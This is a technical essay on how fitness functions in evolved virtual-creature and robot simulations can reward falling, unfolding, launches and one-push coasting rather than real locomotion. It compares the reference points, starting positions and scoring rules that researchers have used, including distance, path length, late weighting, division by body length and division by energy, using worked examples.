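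Sims countered this with an imaginary sloping plane on each side of the cube. Each plane met the floor in front of the creature and slanted up and away from the cube, over the creature's head. The program wedged each creature under its plane until the creature touched both it and the floor, so a tall creature had to start farther back.

Sims did not state the angle of the plane, so this example assumes 45 degrees. If the plane meets the floor 1 meter from the center of the cube, it is 2 meters high at a distance of 3 meters from the center, so a 2-meter pole has to stand there. When the pole topples toward the cube, its tip lands 1 meter from the center. A 5-meter pole has to stand 6 meters away, and its tip also lands 1 meter from the center. A crawler 10 centimeters high starts with its front 1.1 meters from the center, so it only has to move 10 centimeters to match a toppling pole of any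 height.

For a slope of β degrees, the tip of a pole of height L lands at a distance of

1 + L / tan β − L

meters from the center. A steeper plane therefore leaves some advantage to height. At 60 degrees, the tip of a 2-meter pole would land only about 15 centimeters from the center. At 30 degrees, the same pole would fall almost 1.5 meters short of the line where the plane meets the floor. These figures assume that the foot stays in place, and a foot that slides forward during the fall would bring the tip slightly closer.

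Before placing a creature under the plane, the program also let its body relax under gravity until it reached a stable minimum, so a loose or top-heavy body collapsed first and started low. The plane dealt with bodies that were still tall afterward.

The successful strategies Sims listed from the contests still included falling forward while reaching out to land on top of the cube. The two precautions seem to have discouraged falls that relied on height alone, but they still allowed creatures to combine a fall with a powered reach. That is hardly a failure in this contest, since the goal was to get to the cube by any means.

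### Launches at the start of a trial

A program can also give a creature energy by the way it places the body in the world. The simplest case is a drop, because an awkward landing can turn some of the energy of the fall into sideways motion. If all of it went into sliding, friction with a coefficient of μ would stop a body dropped from a height h after a distance of

h / μ.

*EvoRobogami* (2022), a study of how designs made by people affect the evolution of robots, starts each robot with a drop of this kind. The foot of the robot's longest leg begins 2 centimeters above the ground, and the robot then has 30 seconds to walk forward. Even if all the energy from the drop went into sliding, it would add only 4 centimeters at a friction coefficient of 0.5, or little more than a millimeter per second over the trial. The length of the leg matters much more, because a robot with one very long leg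 starts with its body high up and may tip over after landing.

In *Emergent Morphology*, a program dropped each simulated animal into a flat, endless world and ran it for 1,000 time steps. Fitness depended mainly on how far the animal ended up from its starting place, so a lucky bounce or topple in any direction could add to the score.

Overlapping parts can cause a more violent launch. Many simulators push colliding blocks apart with a spring-like force that grows as the blocks sink into each other. If a genotype places two blocks partly inside each other, the spring starts out compressed. With an assumed stiffness of 10,000 newtons per meter, an overlap of 5 centimeters stores 12.5 joules, enough to throw a 1-kilogram block at 5 meters per second.

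Before the trial, Sims's check for overlapping blocks ran a short simulation that pushed the parts away from each other, so any energy this released came out before scoring started. Miconi and Channon took a stricter approach in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*, when they rebuilt Sims's system with more conventional neural networks. Their program rejected any offspring in which two non-neighboring limbs intersected, and bred again until one passed.

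Neither account describes a creature that won by such a launch, so these checks may have been precautions. The closest documented case is in another early Framsticks video, where a creature starts below ground and the simulator pushes it up. The video demonstrated the mechanics, and there is no sign that selection had favored the push.

Energy from overlapping blocks is closer to a simulator error than to a measurement loophole, because nobody could build a body whose solid parts occupy the same space. Taylor and Massey encountered a clearer simulator error. Some of their creatures moved so forcefully that the physics engine could no longer simulate the joints correctly, and the body parts flew off in random directions. Their program counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial when a creature had caused too many. Letting the body settle first would not have prevented this error, because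 it began only once the creature was moving.

Joints can store energy as well. In Sims's system, a joint that started beyond its limit would have a loaded spring, which could unwind during the settling period. Settling would not do the same for an effector, which is off until scoring starts. With Taylor and Massey's actuators, a joint that started far from its target angle could twist hard as the trial began. Settling with the effectors off also would not have stopped Taylor and Massey's unfolding creatures, which folded themselves up only after the trial began.

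### A tower that waits for the trial

A settling period is weakest against stiff, broad-based bodies. The evidence is a calculation, since none of the accounts of walking experiments describes a creature that used the trick.

A rigid box 2 meters tall and 0.2 meters wide can stand on its flat base with its center of mass 1 meter above the floor. With its effectors off, it doesn't fall, with or without friction. Its center of mass is at a stable minimum because any small tilt would raise it, so the box passes the settling test with almost all its potential energy intact.

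To tip the box over one bottom edge, something has to raise the center of mass until it is directly above that edge. For a box of height H and width w, the necessary lift is

½(√(H² + w²) − H).

To tip this box over, an effector has to raise its center of mass by 5 millimeters. The center of mass then drops about 0.9 meters as the box falls onto its side. If the box weighs 10 kilograms, the effector has to supply about half a joule, and the fall releases 89 joules. The center of mass moves 1.1 meters sideways, so over ten seconds the box scores 0.11 meters per second, slightly more than a thin rod of the same height.

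| Width of a 2-meter box | Tilt at which it tips | Lift needed | Drop from standing to lying | Distance moved sideways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 3° | 1 mm | 0.95 m | 1.05 m |
| 0.2 m | 6° | 5 mm | 0.90 m | 1.10 m |
| 0.5 m | 14° | 31 mm | 0.75 m | 1.25 m |
| 1 m | 27° | 118 mm | 0.50 m | 1.50 m |

A wider box is harder to tip but travels farther when it falls. The box needs a moving part to tip itself, and a small flap under one side of the base would be enough. For the 0.2-meter box, the flap has to raise that side by 2 centimeters, with a force that starts at about half the box's weight. The flap could do this at any time, including late in the trial.

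A creature evolved for throwing shows that effectors can topple a standing body. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami selected creatures for how far they could throw a block from their own bodies. One creature, which they called the acrobat, began the trial standing on the block it would throw. It jerked violently, which sent its whole body into a somersault, and released the block when it was upright on its feet. The body then fell to the ground while the block flew on. This was a legitimate way to throw, but in a walking test a similar jerk and fall would move the center of mass forward without a step.

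Settling still makes falling harder to evolve. Unlike a plain column, the tower needs a broad base and a joint that pushes in the right place. But the joint has to push only once, not rhythmically, so the tower may still be easier to evolve than a gait. Sims described no toppling towers among the walkers he evolved with a settling period. This is only mild evidence that the trick was rare or uncompetitive, because he showed just a selection of his best creatures.

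The slanted plane from the cube contest would counter the tower, because it penalizes height whether or not the body is stable. For a walking test, a program could tilt each body a few degrees in several directions before letting it settle. A tilt of 6 degrees would topple the 0.2-meter box, but the half-meter box would need more than 14 degrees. The test would also knock over some legitimate walkers and hoppers with narrow feet, which would then have to start the trial lying down.

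### How later experiments prepare the start

Another option is to start measuring late. Miconi and Channon ignored the first 12.5 of each creature's 100 simulated seconds to penalize creatures that fell down and used their "sheer length" to score well. Unlike Sims, they did not wait for each body to come to rest, and they mention no change to friction or the motors during the delay.

Of their 15 runs, 14 produced some form of locomotion, although one of those started late and was still performing poorly at the end. The successful creatures included crawlers, snakelike bodies and bouncers. These results are encouraging, but they did no comparison runs without the delay, and the long trial probably helped too. If the 2-meter tower fell just after the delay, a crawler moving at only 1.3 centimeters per second would cover the same distance in the remaining 87.5 seconds.

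A fixed delay can also end before a slow movement does. Miconi and Channon's motors turned a joint at a speed set by the controller until the joint reached its limit, 135 degrees from straight. A joint that started straight and turned at less than about 5 percent of top speed would still be moving after 12.5 seconds, so a creature could score by bending slowly.

Framsticks leaves these choices to the researcher. In the standard experiment that Komosinski and Ulatowski outline in *Framsticks*, the program moves each new creature to a random place and sets its starting energy. Their outline has no settling step, but researchers can rewrite the scripts that create and score creatures, so they could add one. In the faster of the two modes that simulate jointed bodies, the sticks are elastic, and Komosinski and Ulatowski note that this limits the size of a body under normal gravity. That limit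 may discourage tall columns even without a rule against them.

Small bodies give similar protection in Evolution Gym, a simulator of soft robots built from square cells. Mertan and Cheney limited robots there to three cells in height, so a full-height column one cell wide that toppled like a rigid box would move its center of mass only two cells. *Beyond Task Reward* (2026) uses a 5-by-5 grid, where the same fall would move it three cells. One of its tasks also rewards forward movement down a staircase. Letting the robot settle first can't remove the potential energy there, because a robot at rest on one step can still fall to the next.

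In a very short trial, a fall can make up more of the measured distance. *Panini* (2026), a method for generating robot designs, scores a body by how far its center of mass moves in two seconds while a fixed, wavelike signal drives its joints. In a sample of 100 random eight-limbed bodies, displacement ranged from 0.34 meters backward to 0.88 meters forward and averaged 0.13 meters forward. A 0.68-meter rod would match the largest backward movement by toppling, which would take a little over a second. Falls could explain part of the spread, but they are less likely to explain the average, since falls in random directions would tend to cancel out.

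The score was also a weak predictor of how well a body would perform after its controller had been trained, with a rank correlation of 0.355 across 31 designs. Falling is one possible reason. Another is that a fixed signal would suit some bodies better than others.

Some training methods end an episode when the robot falls. *Reset Dependence Is Embodied* (2026) examines this practice with 100 jointed robots whose bodies had evolved in earlier work. Its strict method ends an episode when the body sinks below a set fraction of its starting height. The alternative continues training after a fall, so the controller has to cope with whatever position the robot lands in. The paper compares how the two methods affect which bodies look best, but the cutoff also limits how much reward a falling robot can collect.

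A height cutoff works mainly by shortening the trial. If the cutoff were half the starting height, a toppling rod would reach it at a tilt of 60 degrees, after its center of mass had covered 87 percent of the distance it would gain from the whole fall. If the program added up forward progress, the rod would keep that gain, but a walker could keep adding to its score for the rest of the trial. Dividing distance by the time survived would make the loophole worse. A 2-meter rod that started with a one-degree lean would reach the cutoff after about 1.8 seconds and score 0.49 meters per second, nearly five times what it would score in a full ten-second trial.

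## Which point of the body should be tracked?

To score distance, a program needs a point on the body to follow and a starting position to measure from. If a creature ends the trial in its starting posture and facing the same way, every point on its body has moved equally far, so the choice of point affects the score only when the body has turned or changed shape. If no two parts are ever more than D meters apart, the distances they move can differ by at most 2D. For a 1-meter creature that walks 40 meters, that is 5 percent of the distance. But early in an evolutionary run, few creatures travel even their own length, so the choice of point can decide which of them breed.

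### Bodies that unfold

The folded creatures that Taylor and Massey observed earned their scores by shifting their center of mass. They folded up early in the trial, then unfolded in one direction, which moved their center of mass the same way.

Taylor and Massey give no measurements, but a simple body shows how much the trick can earn. Take five flat blocks of equal mass, each 1 meter long, stacked like a folded carpenter's ruler. Seen from above, all five centers are at 0. The body then opens into a straight line while the first block stays put, so the centers end up at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 meters. The center of mass has moved

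(0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 5 = 2 meters.

This scores 0.2 meters per second in a ten-second trial, the same as a 4-meter column that topples. For n blocks of length ℓ, the center of mass moves (n − 1)ℓ/2.

If the blocks are 5 centimeters thick, the folded stack is only 25 centimeters high, so a height limit would be no better than a settling period at stopping it. The same body can also double its score by starting stretched out behind the first block and ending stretched out in front of it. That moves the center of mass 4 meters, the most possible while the first block stays in place. To match this, a crawler would have to move at 0.4 meters per second in a ten-second trial, or 0.08 meters per second in a 50-second trial.

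A creature can move its center of mass by unfolding only if it has something to push against. On a frictionless floor, the center of mass would stay where it was and the first block would slide back 2 meters. On land, friction can hold that block in place. In Taylor and Massey's simulated sea, drag grew with the square of a segment's sideways speed, so a fast sweep pushed harder against the water than a slow one.

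Unfolding needs very little control, because a constant signal is enough to drive it. Miconi and Channon report that before any rhythm has evolved, limbs only turn until they stop or reach the limits of their joints. Creatures like this filled the early, low-scoring phase of their runs. At their motors' top speed of 4 radians per second, a joint bent to its limit would take about 0.6 seconds to straighten. Unfolding, like falling, can therefore evolve well before a gait does.

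A simpler simulator doesn't necessarily prevent the unfolding trick. Miconi and Channon point out that Hornby and Pollack evolved their stick creatures in a simulator that assumed the body was stable at every time step, which ruled out running and jumping. Unfolding slowly could still work there, because the body can pass through a series of stable poses.

### The root, the head and the front edge

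The root is the part from which the program starts building the body, and its position is easy to look up. But evolution determines what grows around it. Unfolding the folded ruler scores nothing if the root is the first block and 4 meters if it is the block at the other end, which is twice the score from tracking the center of mass. If a small root sits at the end of an arm of length a, and the arm is attached to a heavy body that stays still, swinging the arm from back to front can score 2a.

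Tracking the head can also reward movement that doesn't carry the body forward. In *Emergent Morphology*, the fitness function for simulated animals combined distance traveled with smaller terms for what the head did. Some populations swung the head wildly to shift the center of mass, and some used it as a foot. The swinging may have been real locomotion, since a heavy part that jerks back and forth can drag a body across the floor. But if the program had measured distance by the head's position, the last swing would have counted as travel even if the body had stayed where it was.

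Tracking the front edge, whichever point of the body is farthest forward, rewards reach. When a column topples, its front edge moves twice as far as its center of mass. In his cube contests, Sims used the point on the creature's surface nearest the target, which rewards reach in much the same way.

In *Evolving Modular Genetic Regulatory Networks*, Bongard (2002) tracked the front-most unit of each creature. To keep passive falls from scoring, the program measured how far this unit moved only in the second half of the trial, between time steps 250 and 500. It multiplied that distance by the total size of the commands sent to the joints, so a body that sent no commands scored zero even if it fell.

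Forward locomotion didn't evolve in several of the 60 runs. The creatures in those runs either moved at random or evolved to fall over just after step 250, when scoring began. They could use their joints during the unscored half, whereas a body in Sims's settling period must stay up with its effectors off. Tracking the front of the body rewarded falling, because a fall moves the front farther than the middle. The multiplier may also have helped, since a creature that waved its joints while falling would have scored more than one that kept them still.

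### The rear edge

In an earlier version of this system, creatures also grew before they were scored. In Bongard and Pfeifer's *Evolving Complete Agents using Artificial Ontogeny*, each creature started as a single sphere, which swelled and split into more spheres for 300 time steps. It then had 1,000 steps to move north toward a target 20 units away, where a unit is the radius of a new sphere. If the program had measured from the starting point to the front of the body, a creature could have scored 10 units by growing 10 units north and lying still.

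Bongard and Pfeifer measured to the southernmost sphere instead. Growing northward doesn't raise a creature's score, because that sphere stays at the starting point, and growing southward lowers the score before the creature moves. The fittest creatures usually had a long body pointing at the target, with a few outgrowths at the rear that kept them stable. Bongard and Pfeifer attribute this repeated body plan to the task. The measurement may have contributed, because it penalized growth to the south but not to the north. But these creatures moved by sending waves along their bodies, which would favor a long body however distance was measured.

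The rule also discourages falling. The program gave the creatures small random pushes during each trial and averaged the results of ten trials. A tower that toppled north would leave its rear near the starting point and score about zero, while one that toppled south would score roughly minus its own height. If the pushes sent it both ways equally often, falling would lower its average score.

Tracking the rear edge also leaves a loophole, because a creature can score by folding up. If the five-block ruler starts stretched out in a line and folds up over its front block, its rear edge moves forward 4 meters while the front block stays in place. Bongard and Pfeifer describe no creature that did this. Their creatures' joints turned at most 90 degrees either way, so a body could curl up but not fold flat.

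### The part that moved least

In some runs, Taylor and Massey tried scoring a creature by the distance its least-moved part had traveled. If the parts of a body move d₁, d₂ and so on up to dₙ, the score is

min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ).

Under this rule, a creature can't score by moving most of its body while one part stays behind. The table compares the measures for three bodies, each made of five 1-meter blocks. One unfolds over its rear block, one stands 5 meters tall and topples with its foot in place, and one folds up over its front block. A block's position is the position of its center.

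| Point tracked | Unfolding | Toppling | Folding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear or bottom block | 0 m | 0.5 m | 4 m |
| Front or top block | 4 m | 4.5 m | 0 m |
| Front edge | 4 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| Center of mass | 2 m | 2.5 m | 2 m |
| Rear edge | 0 m | 0 m | 4 m |
| Least-moved block | 0 m | 0.5 m | 0 m |

Only the least-moved block gives a low score to all three. The toppling column gets half a meter because the center of its bottom block starts above the foot and ends up beside it. For a column of height L made of n equal blocks, the score is

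L / (2n).

With ten blocks, the most that Taylor and Massey generally allowed, a 5-meter column scores 25 centimeters. With one block it scores 2.5 meters, the same as if the center of mass were tracked, because the least-moved part is the whole body. The measure therefore favors falling creatures with fewer, longer parts. Taylor and Massey's program would have discarded a single block, since it has no working joint, but it would have allowed a long block with a small flap on top, which would score almost as much. A program could avoid this by tracking the corners of every block instead of the centers, because the corners at a planted foot don't move.

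Tracking the foot still gives a falling creature some credit if the foot slides forward. According to Cufaro Petroni's result, when a rod falls on a frictionless table with a small step behind its foot, the foot ends up ahead of where it started by about 6% of the rod's length. For a 2-meter rod, that is about 12 centimeters, compared with the meter or so that its center of mass travels.

A somersault scores much more. If a rod topples and then flips over its far end, the foot travels 2L and the tip travels L, so every point has moved at least the rod's full length. A 2-meter body would score 2 meters if judged by the point that moved least, compared with 3 meters if judged by its center of mass. A single lunge that moves the whole body would also count. No choice of reference point can rule out such movements, because the creature really has moved.

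The measure also penalizes creatures that are beginning to crawl. One that pulls most of its body forward but leaves its last block stuck scores zero, the same as one that never moves. If nearly the whole first generation scores zero, selection has few differences to act on. Tracking the center of mass gives partial credit for partial movement, which helps both early crawlers and creatures that unfold.

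Bongard dealt with a similar shortage of early scores by awarding up to seven points for features that make movement possible, such as having at least three units, a sensor and a motor. Points like these could be used to rank creatures until their least-moved part began to move.

Taylor and Massey don't report how well their measure worked. They thought a careful enough fitness function could presumably catch every unwanted behavior. But they had hoped to evolve creatures from only a high-level description of the task, and each added rule takes the method further from that aim.

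### Where the measurement starts

Even a well-chosen point on the body can give a wrong score if the program measures distance from the wrong starting position. Suppose the program places a leaning 2-meter column on the floor, with friction on, and lets it fall before the trial. The fall moves the center of mass about a meter. If the program measures from where it first placed the column, that meter counts as travel, and the column scores about 0.1 meters per second for lying still through a ten-second trial. Recording the position again when scoring begins fixes this.

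The program can also make a mistake by measuring the start and end of the movement at different points on the body. Suppose a body is a line of five 1-meter blocks, with the root block at one end and centered at 0. Its center of mass is at 2 meters before it moves. A program that subtracts the root's starting position from the final position of the center of mass would credit this body with 2 meters of travel even if it stayed still. Each block added to the far end would add another half meter, so evolution could raise the score by making the body longer.

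Bongard and Pfeifer compared two different points, the original sphere's starting position and the rear sphere's final position, but this gave growth no advantage. Bongard's later rule avoided the problem by comparing the front of the fully grown body at two different times.

### Distance from another moving body

In a throwing task, distance may need to be measured from a point that moves with the creature. Chaumont and colleagues scored their catapults by the distance between the thrown block and the center of gravity of the rest of the creature. If they had measured from where the creature started, it could have raised its score by carrying the block across the floor instead of throwing it. Measuring from the creature's body excludes any distance it carries the block.

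But this also rewards the thrower for moving away from the block. A creature that throws the block 10 meters and topples a meter backward scores 11. A creature could also score by dropping the block and crawling away, although Chaumont and colleagues could stop a trial once the block came to rest, leaving the creature little time.

Recoil adds little distance. If a 10-kilogram body throws a 1-kilogram block at 5 meters per second and nothing holds the body in place, it moves back at 0.5 meters per second. Friction with a coefficient of 0.5 stops it within 3 centimeters.

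Reach also affects the score here, because the block started at the end of the throwing arm, so a creature with a long arm had some distance before it threw anything. Chaumont and colleagues report no creature that won by retreating or by reach alone. Their acrobat's forward momentum carried it to the ground, so it probably ended up closer to the block and lost a little distance. These effects matter little once creatures throw many times their own length, but they could affect which of the first weak throwers survive.

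### What newer systems measure

Recent systems still score robots by displacement. *Panini* does so over a two-second trial, which leaves a walking robot little time to outdistance one that merely unfolds. *Evolution and learning in differentiable robots* (2024) scores net displacement in a chosen direction and trains 10,000 new robots in parallel each generation. Each robot gets 35 rounds of gradient descent, a method that calculates how to adjust every connection in its controller to raise the score. If the tracked point shifts whenever a limb does, gradient descent could find an unfolding movement faster than mutation would, because each small turn of a joint in the right direction would raise the score.

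The reference point also matters when researchers draw conclusions about which bodies move best. A reviewer of *Convergent evolution in silico reveals shape and dynamic principles of directed locomotion* objected that the study drew a broad conclusion about bilateral symmetry in animal evolution from a single measure, speed or distance after 30 seconds. The reviewer considered efficiency, power and the strain on limbs equally relevant. Even when speed is the right measure, the choice of point can favor certain shapes. Tracking the front edge gives long-limbed bodies an advantage in a short trial, and researchers could mistake that advantage for a finding about locomotion.

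## How should movement be counted over the trial?

The program records the position of a point on the body at every time step, and the fitness function has to reduce that record to one number. It could use the straight-line distance from start to finish, the length of the path, or the speed near the end. These measures can rank the same creatures differently, and a creature can score on any of them without moving steadily forward.

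### Sims's choices

For walking, Sims ignored vertical velocity. He gave no reason, but counting it would reward creatures for bouncing on the spot. A 20-centimeter hop takes about 0.4 seconds and moves the body 40 centimeters, up and then down, for an average speed of 1 meter per second. A creature hopping like this would outscore most crawlers. Counting vertical motion would also raise the score for falling. When a 2-meter rod topples, its center of mass follows a quarter circle 1.57 meters long but moves only 1 meter horizontally.

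For swimming, Sims used the creature's maximum distance from its starting point, so that swimming straight would score higher than circling. He also gave extra weight to velocities in the final phase of the trial, so that continued swimming would score higher than a single push at the start. He did not publish how much extra weight he gave them, and he did not mention either rule when describing the walking test.

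### Five creatures and four measures

The table shows scores for five invented creatures in a ten-second trial with no settling period. The early faller topples at once, which moves its center of mass 1 meter. The coaster pushes off and glides 2 meters, stopping by second 4. The crawler moves at a steady 0.08 meters per second. The circler moves at 0.5 meters per second around a circle 0.6 meters across. The late faller stands still for eight seconds, then topples, moving 1 meter. The last column gives the straight-line distance between a creature's positions at seconds 8 and 10, divided by two seconds.

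| Creature | Net displacement | Path length | Maximum distance from start | Speed over the last two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early faller | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 0 m/s |
| Coaster | 2 m | 2 m | 2 m | 0 m/s |
| Crawler | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.8 m | 0.08 m/s |
| Circler | 0.53 m | 5 m | 0.6 m | 0.30 m/s |
| Late faller | 1 m | 1 m | 1 m | 0.5 m/s |

The crawler is the only one of the five that keeps moving forward, and it doesn't come first on any measure.

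Path length, which equals average speed times time, puts the circler far ahead. It would also reward trembling, because a body that rocks 5 centimeters forward and back twice a second covers 2 meters of path in ten seconds, the same as the coaster.

Scoring by maximum distance from the start limits the circler to the width of its circle. Net displacement has the same limit, but the circler completes a lap every 3.8 seconds, so its score could be anything from zero to 0.6 meters depending on when the trial ends. The drawback of maximum distance is that a creature keeps its score even if it swings back to where it started.

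Speed over the last two seconds drops the early faller and the coaster to zero, as Sims intended, but the late faller now scores six times as much as the crawler. Mixing early and late movement doesn't solve this. Suppose the score is the distance covered in the first eight seconds plus w times the distance covered in the last two. The crawler gets

0.64 + 0.16w,

the early faller gets 1, the coaster gets 2 and the late faller gets w. The crawler passes the early faller only when w is above 2.25, and the coaster only when w is above 8.5. At w = 8.5, the crawler scores 2 and the late faller scores 8.5.

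A late fall is harder to evolve than an early one, because a plain column can't balance for long. Making a 2-meter rod's initial lean ten times smaller delays its fall by only about 0.85 seconds, so a rod that landed near the end of a ten-second trial would have to start within about a billionth of a degree of vertical. To fall that late, a creature needs a timer. In Sims's controllers, two units could form one, with the first adding up a constant signal and the second switching on when the total passes a threshold. Some of Bongard's creatures evolved to fall just after scoring began, which is evidence that evolution can find this kind of timing.

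A rule meant to save computing time could also stop creatures from scoring by falling late in the trial. Taylor and Massey ended a trial after a third of its length if the creature had not moved at all. They checked again halfway through, and ended the trial if the creature had covered less than a fifth of the total distance covered by the weakest survivor of the previous generation. In a ten-second trial, a motionless tower would be stopped after just over three seconds. A tower that rocked slightly would pass the first check but would probably fail the second, unless that survivor had barely moved either.

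### Swimmers that push once

The coaster is modeled on the one-push swimmers that trapped some of Taylor and Massey's populations. These swimmers tended to evolve when the score was only the distance the center of mass moved.

Taylor and Massey then tried giving late movement more weight, as Sims had. This helped somewhat, but one-push swimmers still took over fairly often in the early generations. Sims apparently had more success with the same idea.

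The difference may have come partly from the water. In Sims's simulation, drag on a surface was proportional to its speed. Taylor and Massey's drag, which grew with the square of the speed, faded faster as the body slowed. Take two swimmers that push off at 2 meters per second and at first lose speed at the same rate, 4 meters per second every second. With Sims's kind of drag, the swimmer has effectively stopped well before second 8. With drag that depends on the square of the speed, the distance covered after t seconds is

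ln(1 + 2t) meters,

and the swimmer still drifts 21 centimeters in the last two seconds of a ten-second trial. A creature paddling steadily at 0.1 meters per second would cover slightly less in that time, so late weighting would not help it win. Taylor and Massey's swimmers did slow to a halt, so their drift may have been weaker than in this example.

### Any direction or one direction

Weighting late movement means dividing the trial into slices and deciding which directions of movement count in each. Taylor and Massey could count the distance moved in any direction, but this did not reward swimming straight. In the ten-second example, the circler moves 0.6 meters in every two-second slice, for a total of 3 meters, compared with 0.8 for the crawler. They could instead count movement in only one direction, but then they had to choose that direction. Taylor and Massey found such choices easy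 to make, but finding a function that worked usually took considerable experimentation.

Many later studies fix the direction in advance. Mertan and Cheney rewarded progress along one horizontal axis. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) uses a similar formula for soft robots, with a bonus for reaching the end of the course and a penalty of 0.01 for each time step. The penalty favors robots that arrive sooner, but all robots that fail to arrive lose the same 5 points. Early in an evolutionary run, when few arrive, the ranking therefore depends only on how much forward progress robots made, not on when they moved during the trial.

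*Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) measures how far a robot gets in a target direction and penalizes both drifting to the side and taking a long path. These penalties discourage circling, but not falling in the target direction, because a fall follows a nearly straight line. A robot that sways from side to side as it walks takes a longer path, so it would be penalized more than one that falls.

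Scoring movement in only one fixed direction makes high-scoring falls somewhat rarer at the start, but a few are enough for selection to favor falling. If columns topple in random directions, about one in six lands within 30 degrees of the target direction and keeps at least 87 percent of its score.

### How long the trial should last

If the score is net displacement, a longer trial helps the crawler against every other creature in the table, including the late faller. The crawler passes both fallers after 12.5 seconds and the coaster after 25. In the example with drag that depends on the square of the speed, a one-push swimmer covers about 3 meters in 10 seconds and 4.6 meters in 50. To match it, a steady swimmer needs a speed of 0.3 meters per second in the shorter trial and 0.09 in the longer one.

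Longer trials take more computing time. At 50 seconds per trial, a 100-generation run like Sims's involves more than 400 hours of simulated movement, five times as much as with ten-second trials. Taylor and Massey called this a dilemma and said they met it many times. A longer trial made them more confident that a creature would keep moving, but no trial length could guarantee it.

Some studies with two-legged models don't score by distance alone. *A Pathological Condition Affects Motor Modules in a Bipedal Locomotion Model* scored a simulated walker on a weighted sum of its distance before falling and its number of steps, so a model that fell immediately earned very little. *Encoding mechanical intelligence using ultraprogrammable joints* tested each design with 70 combinations of motor frequency and amplitude. The score was the number of combinations in which the design walked for at least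 six seconds without falling, regardless of distance.

### Dividing by body length

A toppling rod's score grows with its height, so an obvious correction is to divide the distance by the length of the body. A rod of length L moves its center of mass L/2, so every rod gets

(L/2) / L = ½.

Growing taller no longer raises the score, which removes the easiest way for a falling creature to improve. But falling is still rewarded. A crawler beats the falling rod only if it covers more than half its own length. The crawler in the table covers 0.8 meters, so it scores 1.6 if it is half a meter long, but only 0.4 if it is 2 meters long. A pole with nearly all its mass at the top scores close to 1 by falling, and a uniform body that topples and then somersaults once scores 1.5.

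The score also depends on when the program measures the creature's length. The five-block creature that unfolds like a carpenter's ruler moves its center of mass 2 meters. It scores 2 if the program divides that distance by its folded length of 1 meter, which is four times a toppling rod's score, but only 0.4 if the program divides by its full length of 5 meters.

In *Bootstrapping Virtual Bipedal Walkers with Robotics Scaffolded Learning*, Zhu, Rong and colleagues (2021) divided the distance walked in 15 seconds by the total length of the leg. They reasoned that a simulation can produce a 1-kilometer creature as easily as a 1-meter one, and that one step by the larger creature should not count for more than 100 steps by the smaller one.

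In their experiment, a longer-legged creature won even after distance was divided by leg length. The best creature that walked on two legs had 1.17-meter legs, and the best one that dragged its long body behind it as a third support had 0.41-meter legs. The two-legged walker scored 37.5 percent higher, so it traveled nearly four times as far. The experiment barely tested whether creatures would score by falling, because the controller already alternated the legs and kept the trunk level, and the trial ended if the upper body sank below half the creature's height. With a freer controller, dividing by leg length could make falling more rewarding. For example, a 2-meter column with 20-centimeter legs would score 5 by toppling.

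Zhu and colleagues based their measure on the Froude number, which biologists use to compare the gaits of animals of different sizes. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, define it as

v² / (gh),

where v is speed, g is the strength of gravity and h is the height of the hip. As a fitness function, the Froude number would bring back the advantage of height. A rod's average speed in a trial of T seconds is L/(2T), so with its full height in place of h, the score is L/(4gT²). Doubling the height would again double the score.

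### Dividing by energy

Sims suggested, as future work, dividing the distance a creature travels by the energy it uses. Engineers use a closely related measure called the cost of transport. *Tensegrity Continuum Robots Enable Task-Adaptive Morphologies for Cooperative Behaviors* (2026) gives the standard formula as

P / (mgv),

where P is average power, m is mass and v is average forward speed. This equals the energy used divided by the body's weight and the distance it travels, so a lower number is better. For that robot, the researchers averaged the power over one full cycle of movement. A fall has no such cycle, because the body doesn't return to its starting posture.

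If the program measures energy over the whole trial instead, a fall looks very efficient. A column that topples unaided uses no energy from its effectors, so its distance divided by its energy is infinite. A stable tower has to tip itself over, but this takes little energy. The 10-kilogram box described earlier, 2 meters tall and 0.2 meters wide, needs about half a joule to tip and moves 1.1 meters, which is roughly 0.04 joules per kilogram per meter. *Forward dynamic simulation of Japanese macaque bipedal locomotion* (Oku, Ide and Ogihara, 2021) gives an estimate of 14.5 joules per kilogram per meter for a simulated monkey, over 300 times as much. The comparison is rough because the monkey's figure includes the energy its body uses at rest and the losses in its muscles.

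Adding a fixed amount of resting energy to every creature's total would make the column's score finite. But the column would still beat any creature that covered less ground, since that creature's total would include the same resting energy plus the energy it used to move.

A better correction is to count lost height as energy used. A 10-kilogram, 2-meter column that falls over would then be counted as using 98 joules to move 1 meter, and any crawler that used less energy per meter would score better. The formulas researchers use for jointed robots generally count only the work done at the joints, so a fall still adds almost nothing to the energy counted.

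### What happened when energy counted

Rebolledo, Zeeuwe and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Energy Efficiency on the Morphology and Behaviour of Evolved Robots*, treated speed and remaining battery charge as separate goals. Their method kept a robot unless another was at least as good on both goals and better on one. They compared ten of these runs with ten that selected for speed alone, each with 100 robots over 100 generations.

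Robots that couldn't move survived among the best trade-offs because no robot could have more charge left than a full battery. The median speed was much lower than in the runs without the energy goal. Of the 1,000 robots in the final generations, only nine exceeded 7 centimeters per second, compared with 91 when speed was the only goal. Among robots with nine joints, however, those from the energy runs were faster, averaging 5.4 centimeters per second compared with 4.3.

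Rebolledo and colleagues allowed only flat bodies, so tall columns could not appear. A tall column that toppled on its own would have had the same full battery as the motionless robots and a higher speed, so it would have replaced them.

Other studies limited how much a creature could gain by saving energy. Lessin, Fussell and colleagues (2015), in *Increasing Behavioral Complexity for Evolved Virtual Creatures with the ESP Method*, divided speed into steps and used efficiency mainly to rank creatures within the same step. With s as the speed, σ as the size of a step, ε as an efficiency score from 0 to 1 and s_max as the maximum speed, the fitness was

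σ(⌊s/σ⌋ + ε) / s_max.

The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number, so perfect efficiency adds at most as much to the score as one step of speed. Suppose each step is 0.1 meters per second. A 2-meter rod that topples in ten seconds without using any energy of its own scores 2, one for speed and one for full efficiency. A walker at 0.25 meters per second scores 2 plus its efficiency, so it beats the rod unless its efficiency is zero. The rod would still beat a crawler at 0.08 meters per second, which can score at most 1.

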